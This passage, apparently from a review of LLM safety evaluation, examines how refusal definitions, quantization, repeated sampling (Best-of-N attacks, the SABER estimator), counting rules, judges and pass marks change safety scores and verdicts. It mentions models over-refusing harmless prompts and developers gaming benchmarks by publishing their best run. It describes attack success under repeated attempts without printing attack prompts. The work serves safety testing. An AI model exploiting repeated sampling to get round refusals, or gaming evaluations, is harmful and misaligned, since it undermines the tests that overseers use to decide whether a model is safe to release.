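How refusal is defined can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the request in a new conversation. The table shows how often two of the models predicted correctly under each definition of refusal.

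| Model | Partial refusals count as refusals | Only full refusals count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.2 is ahead by 9 points with the lenient definition and behind by 23 with the strict one, although the predictions and answers are the same in both columns. According to Gondil, GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often decline a request but offer something related, while Llama tends to either refuse completely or answer. Only partial refusals changed category, so they must make up at least 32% of GPT-5.2's answers.

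This ranking measures how well the models predict their own behaviour, not how safe they are, and the study did not measure flips between identical requests. But the same relabelling would lower GPT-5.2's refusal rate by at least 32 points and barely change Llama's. The definition of refusal could therefore heavily affect how their safety scores compare and whether either model reaches a pass mark.

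### A cut-off set on one group of prompts and used on another

Even a well-placed cut-off can end up with many answers close to it when the prompts change. Aziz and colleagues studied this in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts translated into 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages, but only 43.9% in six languages with little text online, such as Swahili and Khmer.

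For every prompt, the researchers computed a harmfulness score, which measures how far the model's internal activity lies along the line from its average for harmless prompts to its average for harmful ones. In most of the languages, the score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well. But harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages scored lower, so fewer of them reached the range where the model usually refuses.

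Aziz and colleagues then built a classifier from such scores. They strengthened the harmfulness signal in prompts the classifier labelled harmful and removed that signal from the others. They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones. With a classifier and cut-off based only on the widely used languages, Llama 3.1 8B's selectivity in the low-resource languages fell from 26.6 points to 19.0. When they added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the language being tested, it rose to 41.5. The examples changed both the classifier and the cut-off, so the improvement may not be due to the cut-off alone.

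The remaining errors were closer to the cut-off than the successes. The table gives the average distances, which are comparable only within a row because each model has its own scale.

| Model | Harmful, newly refused | Harmful, still not refused | Harmless, newly refused | Harmless, still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.460 | 0.324 | 0.342 | 0.526 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.551 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 1.120 |
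| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 0.319 | 0.419 | 0.703 |

A threshold in a crowded region would produce this pattern, but it explains only some of the failures. Of the harmful prompts that each model failed to refuse, the classifier had correctly labelled 67.8% for Qwen, 50.3% for Llama and 6.3% for Gemma. Moving the threshold would not fix those failures. The study also sampled only one answer per prompt, at temperature 0, so it shows where errors occur but not how often answers flip.

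### Compression and margins

Compressed models offer a more direct test, because researchers can often measure each decision's margin, which is its distance from the threshold. Quantization, the most common form of compression, rounds a model's parameters to fewer bits so that the model can run on a laptop or phone. This shifts the model's scores slightly, and a decision flips if its score moves towards the threshold by more than the margin.

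The shift happens once, between the original model and its compressed copy, so the formula simplifies further. The share of changed decisions is about f(t) times the average size of the shift. Kim (2026) proves a version of this for small shifts in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, without assuming that the noise is normally distributed.

Kim's experiments concern image classifiers, not refusals. He removed a large share of each classifier's parameters but kept the same rule for accepting confident predictions and sending the least confident, about 10%, to a human reviewer. In one test, accuracy fell only from 94.53% to 94.39%, but 8.5% of the accept-or-review decisions changed. Kim also proves that two classifiers can give every image the same label and still disagree on any share of these decisions, because confidence can cross the rule's cut-off without the label changing.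 Updating a safety classifier with a fixed cut-off could likewise change many of its decisions while barely changing its accuracy.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, derives almost the same formula for a language model's choice of the next token:

share of changed tokens ≈ ρ(0) · E|Δg| / 2

Here g is the margin between the two leading tokens, ρ(0) is the density of margins near zero, and E|Δg| is the average size of the shift in the margin. The formula includes a factor of one half because only shifts towards a tie can change the choice. Felicio compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The formula has no fitted constant, and the typical ratio of actual to predicted changes was between 0.93 and 1.09 on the five sets of text. About half of the shifts pointed towards a tie, as the formula assumes.

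These are choices of single tokens in a fixed text, and Felicio does not study how they combine into a whole answer, such as a refusal.

Other work on decisions besides refusals also suggests that flips are concentrated among close decisions. If noise is normal and the density of margins is constant, 98% of flips should have margins of less than two standard deviations of the noise. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found 89% to 100% in compressed reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. In *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026), about half of the nearly tied token choices changed, as expected if chance decided them. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026), the 16.3% of questions on which the original model was least sure accounted for 86% to 100% of one model's flips.

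### What compression does to refusals

In studies of refusals, weakly held decisions also change first, but the evidence fits the assumption of random noise less well. *QuantiBias* (2026) uses the noise-and-threshold formula to explain why compressed models endorsed biased statements more often in open-ended text while their refusals held up. It attributes this to the refusals' wide margins. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cites two further studies. Razan and Shivam found that the weakest refusals were the ones that broke, but that a random-noise model predicted too few flips. Wu and colleagues found that compression shrinks margins instead of adding random noise.

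Kaya tested three small chat models under conditions in which many replies fell close to the refusal boundary. An 8-bit copy is nearly indistinguishable from the original on ordinary text, but it changed up to a tenth of the labels:

| Model | Labels changed by 8-bit compression | Change in the rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points |
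| Qwen 3 4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points |

Chance could explain every change in the overall rate. Repeated runs of the original Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B produced identical text, so server noise did not cause those models' flips. The labels are less certain, because the judge agreed with human labels on only 78% to 90% of replies.

About twice as many labels changed at 4 bits as at 8 bits. The *QuantiBias* formula assumes that σ doubles with every bit removed, which would make it 16 times as large at 4 bits. With a constant density, flips should also have risen 16-fold, or until nearly every prompt near the threshold was affected. Kaya's explanation for the 8-bit flips may account for the smaller increase. Once a small error changes an early token, the reply can end up with either label, and a larger error adds little. The formula therefore works better for single choices than for complete answers.

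Compression can also push refusals in one direction. On 400 separate prompts, the 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It switched to refusing on 54 prompts and to complying on 13, a split far too uneven for symmetric noise. It also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style, so its threshold in the formula had moved without it getting any better at recognising harm.

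To test whether any error of that size would have the same effect, Kaya added random errors to the models that were as large as the real rounding errors. The effects of these random errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed the estimated change in behaviour. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular rounding error, and neither the number of bits nor the model's performance on ordinary text predicted it.

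An average over many models can hide such shifts. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), small models refused on average 18.6% of harmless prompts before compression and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Testers can distinguish a moved threshold from added noise by counting flips in each direction. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses the share of refused prompts that become compliant as its main measure. This share captures the more dangerous kind of flip, but the same value could come either from noise that leaves the overall refusal rate unchanged or from a general loss of refusals. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed copy with its own original and using an 8-bit copy as a baseline for the flips that any small change would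 cause.

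## What repeated attempts do to a low failure rate

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. A failure is any answer that the judge counts as unsafe. If a prompt has probability p of failure on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N independent attempts is 1 − (1−p)^N. The risk at N attempts is the average of this chance over all the prompts in a test. It depends on how p varies between prompts, so a tester cannot calculate it from the average failure rate alone.

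### One failure rate, three risks

Suppose three models each fail on 9.1% of answers (one in 11) when a tester sends every prompt once. With model A, one prompt in 11 always fails and the rest never do. With model B, the probability p that a prompt fails on each attempt varies across prompts, following a Beta distribution (which covers values between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.4 and 4. About 30% of its prompts have a p below 1%, and about 15% have a p above 20%. With model C, every prompt has a p of 9.1%.

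| | Risk at 1 attempt | At 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 | Two answers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0% |
| Model B | 9.1% | 40.7% | 73.6% | 89.4% | 13.5% |
| Model C | 9.1% | 61.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 16.5% |

All three models average the same number of unsafe answers, about nine per prompt in 100 attempts. An operator who only wants to know how many unsafe answers to expect can therefore treat them as equal. But the models differ greatly in whether a persistent user can get an unsafe answer to a particular request.

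A second answer to each prompt is enough to distinguish model A from B and C, because A's answers never disagree. It is much less useful for distinguishing B from C, whose disagreement rates are only 3 points apart. The gap between B and C at 100 attempts comes from prompts with a very small p, and two answers give little information about those prompts.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* proposes a way to predict the risk at many attempts from a smaller test. The researchers, from the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research, call it SABER (scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk). They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, which has a density proportional to

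p^(α−1) · (1−p)^(β−1)

and a mean of α/(α+β). If α is below 1, the density rises steeply towards zero, so many prompts have a tiny p.

To estimate α and β, a tester sends each prompt n times and counts its failures, k. The simplest approach would be to fit the curve to the observed rates k/n, but these are unreliable when n is small. A prompt with p = 0.03 shows no failures in ten answers about three-quarters of the time. SABER works with the counts directly. The probability of k failures in n answers is proportional to

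B(α+k, β+n−k) / B(α, β)

where B is the Beta function, the integral that makes the density's total equal 1. The estimates are the values of α and β that make the counts for all the prompts most likely.

The share of prompts with no failure in N attempts is the average of (1−p)^N, which for a Beta distribution is exactly B(α, β+N)/B(α, β). As N grows, this approaches C·N^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The risk is therefore approximately

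1 − C·N^(−α)

For model B, C is about 1.69, and the formula gives a risk of 73.2% at 100 attempts, compared with the exact 73.6%. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of prompts that have not yet failed by 10^(−α), or about 0.40 here. A larger α makes this share shrink faster. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, but the formula leaves no doubt.)

The researchers mainly use a version that starts from the measured risk at n attempts, R, and takes only α from the fit:

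1 − (1 − R)·(n/N)^α

Starting from model B's 73.6% at 100 attempts, this gives 89.5% at 1,000, very close to the exact 89.4%.

The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, two models (GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B), three attack methods and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations of model, attack and judge, 10,000 attempts were made per request, which gave an accurate measure of the risk at 1,000 attempts. SABER then predicted that risk from 100 of those attempts, drawn at random.

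The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed failure rate p into 1 − (1−p)^N, had an average error of 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it sets p to 0 for any request with no failures in 100 attempts.

SABER's average error in this test is 1.66 points, based on the 12 errors in the paper's results table. The figure of 1.25 in the introduction is wrong. Each error in the table compares the true risk with the mean of five predictions, so a tester who runs the procedure once should expect a slightly larger error. In a separate analysis in the paper, that error is 1.8 points for the same number of attempts.

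Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, the worst by 6 points, and underestimates are the more dangerous error in a safety test. The method was less accurate at predicting how many attempts it would take for 95% of requests to fail. Using data from 200 attempts per request, the researchers predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases where the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

The fitted distributions also show that a single-attempt failure rate can be misleading. In one combination with Llama 3.1 8B, they imply a failure rate of about 3% at one attempt, and the measured risk at 1,000 attempts was 88%. In one with GPT-4.1 mini and the same judge, the implied rate was higher, at about 23%, but the risk at 1,000 attempts was lower, at 72%. The second combination had many more requests with a p very close to zero.

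SABER needs repeated answers to each prompt, because one answer per prompt contains no information about how p varies between prompts. It doesn't need many repeats if new prompts are available. In a simulation with 10,000 answers in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With 100 answers per prompt, the average prediction error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points when the researchers used only 40 of the 159 HarmBench prompts.

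### Prompts that never fail

The main objection to SABER is that its Beta distribution gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Under SABER, every prompt has some chance of failing, however small, so the predicted risk always approaches 100% as attempts increase. That prediction would be wrong for a product with a filter that blocks certain requests every time.

The researchers acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest adding a share of prompts, π, that never fail. The risk then becomes

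(1−π)·(1 − C·N^(−α))

which levels off at 1−π. Their main predictions do not include this share.

Leaving out prompts that never fail can greatly change the estimated risk. Suppose that half of a fourth model's prompts never fail and that p follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1.74 and 7.83 for the rest. This model fails on 9.1% of single answers, and two answers to the same prompt disagree 13.5% of the time, both the same as for model B. But its risk is 49% at 100 attempts and can never exceed 50%, while model B's is 74% at 100 attempts and about 98% at 100,000.

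With a hundred answers per prompt, a tester could tell these two models apart, but would usually miss much lower failure rates. A prompt with p = 0.0001 has a 99% chance of producing no failures in 100 attempts, in which case it looks the same as a prompt with p = 0, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000.

The evidence that a Beta distribution fits is mixed. It passed the researchers' own statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations, and they attribute the other results to borderline statistics or an excess of requests with rates near 0 or 1. Passing is fairly weak evidence of a good fit, since 159 requests may be too few to reveal a moderate misfit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that in independent data, many prompts never failed in 100 attempts and a single Beta distribution did not fit.

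SABER's tests all involved attacks, but Broadwater and Broadwater repeatedly sent unchanged prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, and their data allow a rough check on ordinary repeats. A Beta distribution that matches their results at five answers per prompt has an α of about 0.044. It predicts that about 26% of prompts will fail within 150 attempts, close to the actual 27.3%.

The Beta assumption works well here over the range the test covered. On the same curve, it would take more than a million attempts for half of the prompts to fail, so the limit of 100% has little practical meaning for this model. The Beta distribution's assumption that every prompt has some chance of failing is a more serious problem when α is larger and someone extrapolates far beyond the data.

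### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

Engineers expose electronic components to heat, vibration or high voltage to make their weaknesses appear sooner. Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing applies this idea to language models by sending the same prompts many times at several temperature settings. Two papers by the same researcher describe the method. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) used about 225 prompts, and the longer paper used about 90. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public test set organised by type of risk.

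Both papers cover GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model first answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, to imitate an ordinary benchmark. It then answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

In the longer paper, Broadwater reports benchmark scores of 0.978 for Gemma and 0.989 for GPT-OSS. These are nearly the same, but the failure rates over 100 repeats were 19.5% and 7.8%. The comparison depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

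| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers that do not clearly refuse | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma fails more often under every definition, so the ranking of the two models is fairly secure. The size of the gap is uncertain because most of Gemma's failures were answers that did not clearly refuse, and the judge was instructed to give this label even to a safe reply if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request.

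Repeating prompts more times does not raise the average failure rate, although Broadwater attributes the contrast between the benchmark scores and the failure rates to the extra repeats. The benchmark gives 1 point for a safe answer, 0.5 for one that does not clearly refuse and 0 for other failures. Scored this way, the labels from the 100 repeats would give Gemma about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. The published scores are 0.10 and 0.06 higher, on the same prompts at the same temperature. Sampling error is unlikely to explain Gemma's gap, and the paper does not offer another explanation.

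The shorter paper also provides only weak evidence that a few answers per prompt hide the differences between models. With three answers per prompt, three of the models already had failure rates between about 7% and 11%, and the fourth had a rate of 31.9%. Broadwater describes the models as broadly similar at this stage, but a tester would have noticed the fourth model's higher rate. The paper also reports that models with similar benchmark scores differed by up to a factor of two in their failure rates when prompts were repeated.

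Repeats do add information about individual prompts. With three answers each, 81.7% of model-prompt pairs had no failures, while several prompts failed all three times. Only more answers can show which of the apparently safe prompts sometimes fail. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilized after about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. Collecting 50 answers to each of 225 prompts was put at $0.95 per model, compared with $0.06 for three, so cost is a poor reason to skip the repeats for a small model.

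Broadwater also estimates how many failures a product will have by multiplying the failure rate by the number of requests, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 requests for Gemma. This works for any spread of p, but only if users send requests like those in the test. Most requests to a real product are harmless. Even a different set of risky prompts can change the result. In an earlier calibration run, the same Gemma model failed on 5.5% of answers at temperature 0, compared with 19.5% later.

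### How the counting rule changes the result

A prompt with several answers needs a rule for turning them into one result. The two most extreme rules are to count it as a failure if any answer fails, or only if every answer fails. For the three example models, ten attempts would give:

| | At least one of ten fails | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Model B | 40.7% | 0.02% |
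| Model C | 61.4% | under 0.01% |

The order of the models reverses between the two columns. Model C looks worst if one failure in ten answers counts against it and safest if all ten must fail, although its behaviour is the same in both.

Counting a request as failed if any of its answers fails can greatly raise the measured failure rate. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B once each, none of their three scoring procedures found a failure. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one failure was 50% by the rating procedure, 80% by a trained classifier, and 100% by keyword matching.

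The zero and the 50% are compatible. If every request had a p of 0.7%, half of them would fail at least once in 100 attempts, and a test with one answer to each of 50 requests would show no failures about 70% of the time. A perfect score on such a small test is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing over repeated attempts. The gap between 50% and 100% comes from the scoring, because a single false alarm among 100 answers makes a request count as a failure.

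The number of attempts can also change which of two attack methods looks stronger. Nguyen and colleagues compared two methods on Vicuna 7B, another open-weight model. The first had a success rate of 32% with one answer per request, and the second had a rate of 64% with up to 25. When both were limited to five answers, the first method's rate was 66% and the second's was 16%. The change also restricted how the second method searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment to check for chance. The result is still a good reason to distrust a ranking of attacks, or of the defences tested against them, that does not state how many attempts each attack had.

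Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, prefer the opposite rule, counting an attack as successful only if a judge returns a harmful verdict every time. In 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the reported success rates by 12 to 24 points. The reduction disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so it came from inconsistent judging. Its exact size is uncertain because the paper gives the number of prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

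They conclude that relying on a single verdict exaggerates success rates. Their data do not establish this, because requiring an inconsistent judge to label an answer harmful more times must lower the rate whether or not the original rate was too high. Suppose a judge correctly labels a harmful answer 95% of the time, independently at each try. Ten verdicts would all be correct only about 60% of the time, so requiring ten harmful labels would discard about 40% of the harmful answers and make the model look safer than it is.

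If a judge labels the same answer ten times, taking the majority verdict is a sensible way to remove random judging errors, because the verdicts should ideally all match. But a majority vote over ten different answers could hide a real failure. A tester can first use the majority verdict to label each answer, then count how many answers failed.

The number of attempts can also overstate how thoroughly a tester has examined a prompt, because a hundred answers from a model that nearly always repeats itself contain little more information than one. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature 0. The answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

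## How a pass mark turns a safety score into a verdict

The best argument for testing a model with one answer per prompt is that flips mostly cancel out. Between two runs of the same test, some answers change from refusal to compliance and others change the other way, so the total changes much less than the individual labels, as Kaya found with 8-bit compression. A buyer or regulator who cares only about the total can reasonably ignore most flips, unless the total is close to a pass mark.

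### The variance of a safety score

Take a fixed set of N harmful prompts on which the acceptable answer is a refusal. The model complies with prompt i with probability pᵢ, and one run collects one answer per prompt. The label of a single answer then has variance pᵢ(1−pᵢ), which is half of that prompt's flip probability. If the answers are independent, their variances add, and turning the number of refusals into a share divides the variance by N². The variance of the safety score from run to run is therefore

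(1/N²) · Σ pᵢ(1−pᵢ) = F/(2N)

where F is the average flip probability over the N prompts.

With F = 5% and N = 1,000, the variance is 0.000025 and the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points. On average, 50 of the 1,000 prompts get different labels in two runs. Each change is equally likely to go either way, so the net change is typically about √50, or seven prompts, which changes the score by 0.7 percentage points.

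A flip probability of 5% is realistic for small models. When Larsen scored answers with two labels, the less common label averaged 2.4% or 3.2% of a prompt's twenty answers, depending on how he counted partial compliance. The average flip probability is at most twice these figures, or 4.8% and 6.4%. With his 876 prompts, the standard deviation of the score is then at most 0.5 or 0.6 points.

The usual formula for the margin of error of a percentage gives a larger standard deviation. For a model that complies with 5% of prompts, it is √(0.05 × 0.95/1,000), or 0.69 points. The formula assumes that the tester draws 1,000 new prompts for each test, so the result includes variation from the choice of prompts, which contributes about 0.47 points by itself in this example. A tester who reports a spread should therefore state whether it describes another run on the same prompts or a run on a different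 set.

### Close to the pass mark

A pass mark reduces the score to pass or fail, and this verdict can flip between runs just as an answer can. Let d be the model's long-run average score minus the pass mark, and let σ be the standard deviation of the score from run to run. The chance of passing one run is about Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. If this chance is q, two runs give different verdicts with probability 2q(1−q).

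| Average score above the pass mark | Chance of passing one run | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 points | 69% | 43% |
| 0.5 points | 84% | 27% |
| 1 point | 97.7% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 points | 99.9% | 0.3% |

How often flipping changes the verdict depends on how far a model's average score is from the pass mark. With the example's standard deviation of 0.5 points and a pass mark of 95%, a model that averages 95.25% would fail almost a third of the time, while one that averages 96% would rarely fail.

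Averaging several runs reduces the standard deviation by a factor of the square root of the number of runs, so a model 0.25 points above the mark would pass about 95% of the time if the tester averaged 11 runs. This would require 11,000 answers, which are cheap to generate with most text models.

A developer can also exploit the noise by repeating the test and publishing only the best result. A model that averages 0.25 points below the mark has a 31% chance of passing a single run, but a 67% chance of passing at least once in three runs. Even a model that averages a full point below the mark has a 21% chance of passing at least once in ten runs. A published pass is therefore much weaker evidence if readers don't know how many times the developer ran the test.

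Testers can guard against lucky passes by requiring a higher score than the standard. If the standard is 95% and the required score is 95.8%, a model that averages exactly 95% will pass only about 5% of the time. But a model that averages 95.25% will now usually fail even though it meets the standard, and verdicts for models close to 95.8% will be as unstable as they were for models close to 95% before. Verdicts become steadier overall only if the standard deviation is smaller or fewer models are near the pass mark.

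### Shifts that more prompts do not remove

The formula F/(2N) assumes the conditions stay the same. If the tester changes the judge, the new judge labels every answer, so the labels no longer change independently. A stricter judge lowers the score by roughly the same amount however many prompts the test contains.

Such a shift can easily exceed the random variation. Larsen compared two judges on the same 35,005 answers, and the Llama judge labelled 87.0% as refusals while the Claude judge labelled 80.4%. The 6.6-point gap is about 13 times the standard deviation in the example above, and none of it came from flips in the models' behaviour.

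A larger test can make two testers disagree more often, for example when a model averages 0.25 points above the pass mark with one tester's judge and 0.75 points below it with the other's stricter judge.

| | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing with the lenient judge | 69% | 94% |
| Chance of passing with the strict judge | 7% | under 0.001% |
| Chance that the two testers disagree | 67% | 94% |

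The larger test gives each tester a more repeatable verdict, which they might take as a sign that the verdict is correct. The testers disagree because they use different judges, so they can settle the disagreement only by comparing both judges with human labels or by agreeing on one standard.

Wording can cause shifts of a similar or larger size, as Zhang and colleagues showed by replacing single words. If one person writes a whole test in one style, the style affects every prompt, so adding a thousand more by the same writer will not average out its effect.

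A tester who has to choose should spend more effort on checking the judge than on server load, although the differences of up to about one point in Kadadekar's experiments could still change a verdict near a pass mark. Compression is a bigger risk than server load, as Kaya's 4-bit results showed.

### Fixed and generated prompts

A test's prompts can matter even more than its judge. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) compared the safety scores of 24 models on an existing leaderboard, aiXamine, with their scores on newly generated prompts. aiXamine averages nine public tests with fixed prompts. A language model wrote the new prompts, which were harmful requests based on documented incidents involving AI, and the researchers kept those that best separated the models.

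The table shows seven of the 14 models in the main results. Each figure is the share of answers that a judge counted as safe.

| Model | Fixed prompts | Generated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Phi-4 | 99.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 95.6% | 96.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.8% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 93.1% | 55.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85.6% | 99.1% |

Qwen 3.5 27B rose from last place among the 14 models to third. With a pass mark of 93%, 12 of the 14 would pass on the fixed prompts and six on the generated ones. Eight verdicts would change, seven from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

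Random flips cannot explain this. The generated safety set has 1,768 prompts, so the standard deviation of any model's score from run to run is at most 1.2 points.

The fixed scores also show that many models can score close to a pass mark. Five of the 14 models scored between 96.9% and 97.3%. If a regulator set the mark at 97% and each score had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an average of two of the 14 models would get different verdicts in two runs of the whole leaderboard. With a mark of 90%, the verdicts would almost never differ. Many developers try to do well on the same tests, so scores tend to bunch near the top, where a demanding pass mark is also likely to be.

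Deniz and colleagues trace much of the reordering to the leaderboard's mix of tests. Seven of the nine check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the other two check whether a moderation program flags the model's output. The researchers compare rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

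Models' average scores across all nine tests had a tau of −0.016 with the ranking on the generated prompts. Averaging only the seven refusal tests raised tau to 0.670, which means that about five in six pairs of models kept their order. The other two tests measured moderation and ranked models roughly the opposite way. The near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether refusals carry over to new prompts, because most of the disagreement disappears when the moderation tests are left out.

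The explanation is convincing for aiXamine but less so as a general rule. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten models on another leaderboard, HELM Safety, and say they found the same pattern. But HELM's overall average agreed slightly better with the generated prompts (a tau of 0.600) than its refusal-only average did (0.511). For the same ten models, aiXamine's overall average had a tau of 0.467, compared with −0.016 for all 24. Ten models are too few to distinguish these values, but the headline correlation depends heavily on which models are compared.

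Scores on the generated prompts also don't estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. The selection procedure gave most weight to prompts that some models handled safely and others did not, which spreads the scores apart by design. Llama 3.3 70B's score of 51.7% means that it did badly on prompts chosen to separate models. A pass mark of 93% has no natural meaning on such a set, because the scores depend on how hard the selected prompts are.

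Three independent runs of the whole procedure, each with new prompts, ranked about 97% of model pairs in the same order. With a second judge, no model moved more than two places in the ranking. This is good evidence that the reordering does not depend on one batch of prompts or one judge.

But two judges can rank models in the same order and still disagree about which ones pass. If the second judge scored every model 5 points lower, several could fall below the pass mark. To check whether verdicts are robust, a tester has to compare the scores themselves, or grade each model against another model that took the same test with the same judge.

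### The AILuminate grades

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, took the second approach. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of its safety benchmark, which sends a chatbot single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of language models then labels whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. The score is the percentage of answers that do, so a lower score is better.

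Most of the grades depend on the score divided by the score of a reference system:

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% violating answers |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's score |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times |
| Poor | 3 times or more |

The reference score is the second-best score among models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so at least two such models always get Good or better. One stated aim of the overall grade is to help non-experts make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy or release a system.

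Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, errors by the evaluator (the group of judge models), and variation in the answers to the same prompt. Evaluator error is the largest, from what they have observed. They estimate its effect by calculating how far the evaluator's two error rates could move the score, and they acknowledge that the resulting range can cover more than one grade. They give no comparable estimate for variation between answers.

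A rough calculation supports their ordering. Suppose the reference scores 2%, so that Good covers 1% to 3%, and the test has 10,000 prompts. A model that also scores 2% would have a run-to-run standard deviation of at most 0.14 percentage points. The nearest grade boundary is a full point away, so chance flips would almost never change the grade. Only a model very close to a boundary would have an unstable grade.

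The grades for single hazards are less reliable. If the 10,000 prompts were split equally among the 12 categories, each would have about 833. In the worst case, where the model has the same 2% chance of a violation on every prompt, a category would fall outside Good in about 5% of runs, and the chance that at least one of the 12 would fall outside it is about 46%. A company that looks for its weakest category after a single run may therefore pick one that scored badly by chance.

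Evaluator error is harder to remove. MLCommons chose an evaluator that rarely misses a violation, so it labels many acceptable answers as violations. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the grades are mostly unaffected because the reference's score has the same bias. That is true for missed violations, because if the evaluator misses 10% of every model's violations, the tested model's score and the reference's score both fall by 10% and their ratio stays the same.

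False alarms do not cancel in this way, because they add nearly the same amount to every score and so pull every ratio towards 1. Suppose the evaluator misses nothing but wrongly flags 2% of acceptable answers, and the reference's true rate of violations is 2%. Its measured score is then 3.96%, and other models would get these grades:

| True rate of violations | Correct grade | Measured ratio to the reference | Grade received |
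|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 0.51 | Good |
| 1% | Very Good | 0.75 | Good |
| 2% | Good | 1.00 | Good |
| 4% | Fair | 1.49 | Good |
| 6% | Poor | 1.99 | Fair |

A model that never gave a violating answer would get the same grade as one that gave them twice as often as the reference. The 2% is only an illustration, and a lower rate of false alarms would distort the grades less, but the error would be in the same direction. The best models lose most of their advantage, and the worst look closer to average than they are. The Excellent grade is especially vulnerable because it depends on the score itself rather than a ratio. A model can expect to reach it only if the evaluator wrongly flags fewer than about one in 1,000 of its answers.

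The false-alarm rate may also vary between models. Evaluators tend to err more often on hedged answers, so a model that explains, warns and redirects could get a worse grade than an equally safe one that declines. Having people check a sample of each model's answers would reveal this. MLCommons has people check a small percentage of answers, though mainly to verify the evaluator's accuracy.

Grading against a reference also raises the standard over time, by design, because the reference's rate of violating answers will fall as small open models improve. A model with 2.8% violating answers gets Good when the reference has 2%, because the ratio is 1.4. If the reference improves to 1.5%, the ratio becomes 1.87 and the unchanged model drops to Fair. A grade therefore has to come with the version of the benchmark, so MLCommons requires publishers to state the version and to mark results from withdrawn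 versions as obsolete.

MLCommons also restricts which products can use a grade. An advertised system must have the same system prompt, weights and safety features as the tested one, and a company that adds a new system prompt must present the result as untested. This rule deals with some of the systematic shifts described above. For example, a compressed copy has different weights, so it would need its own test.

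### What the new audit laws require

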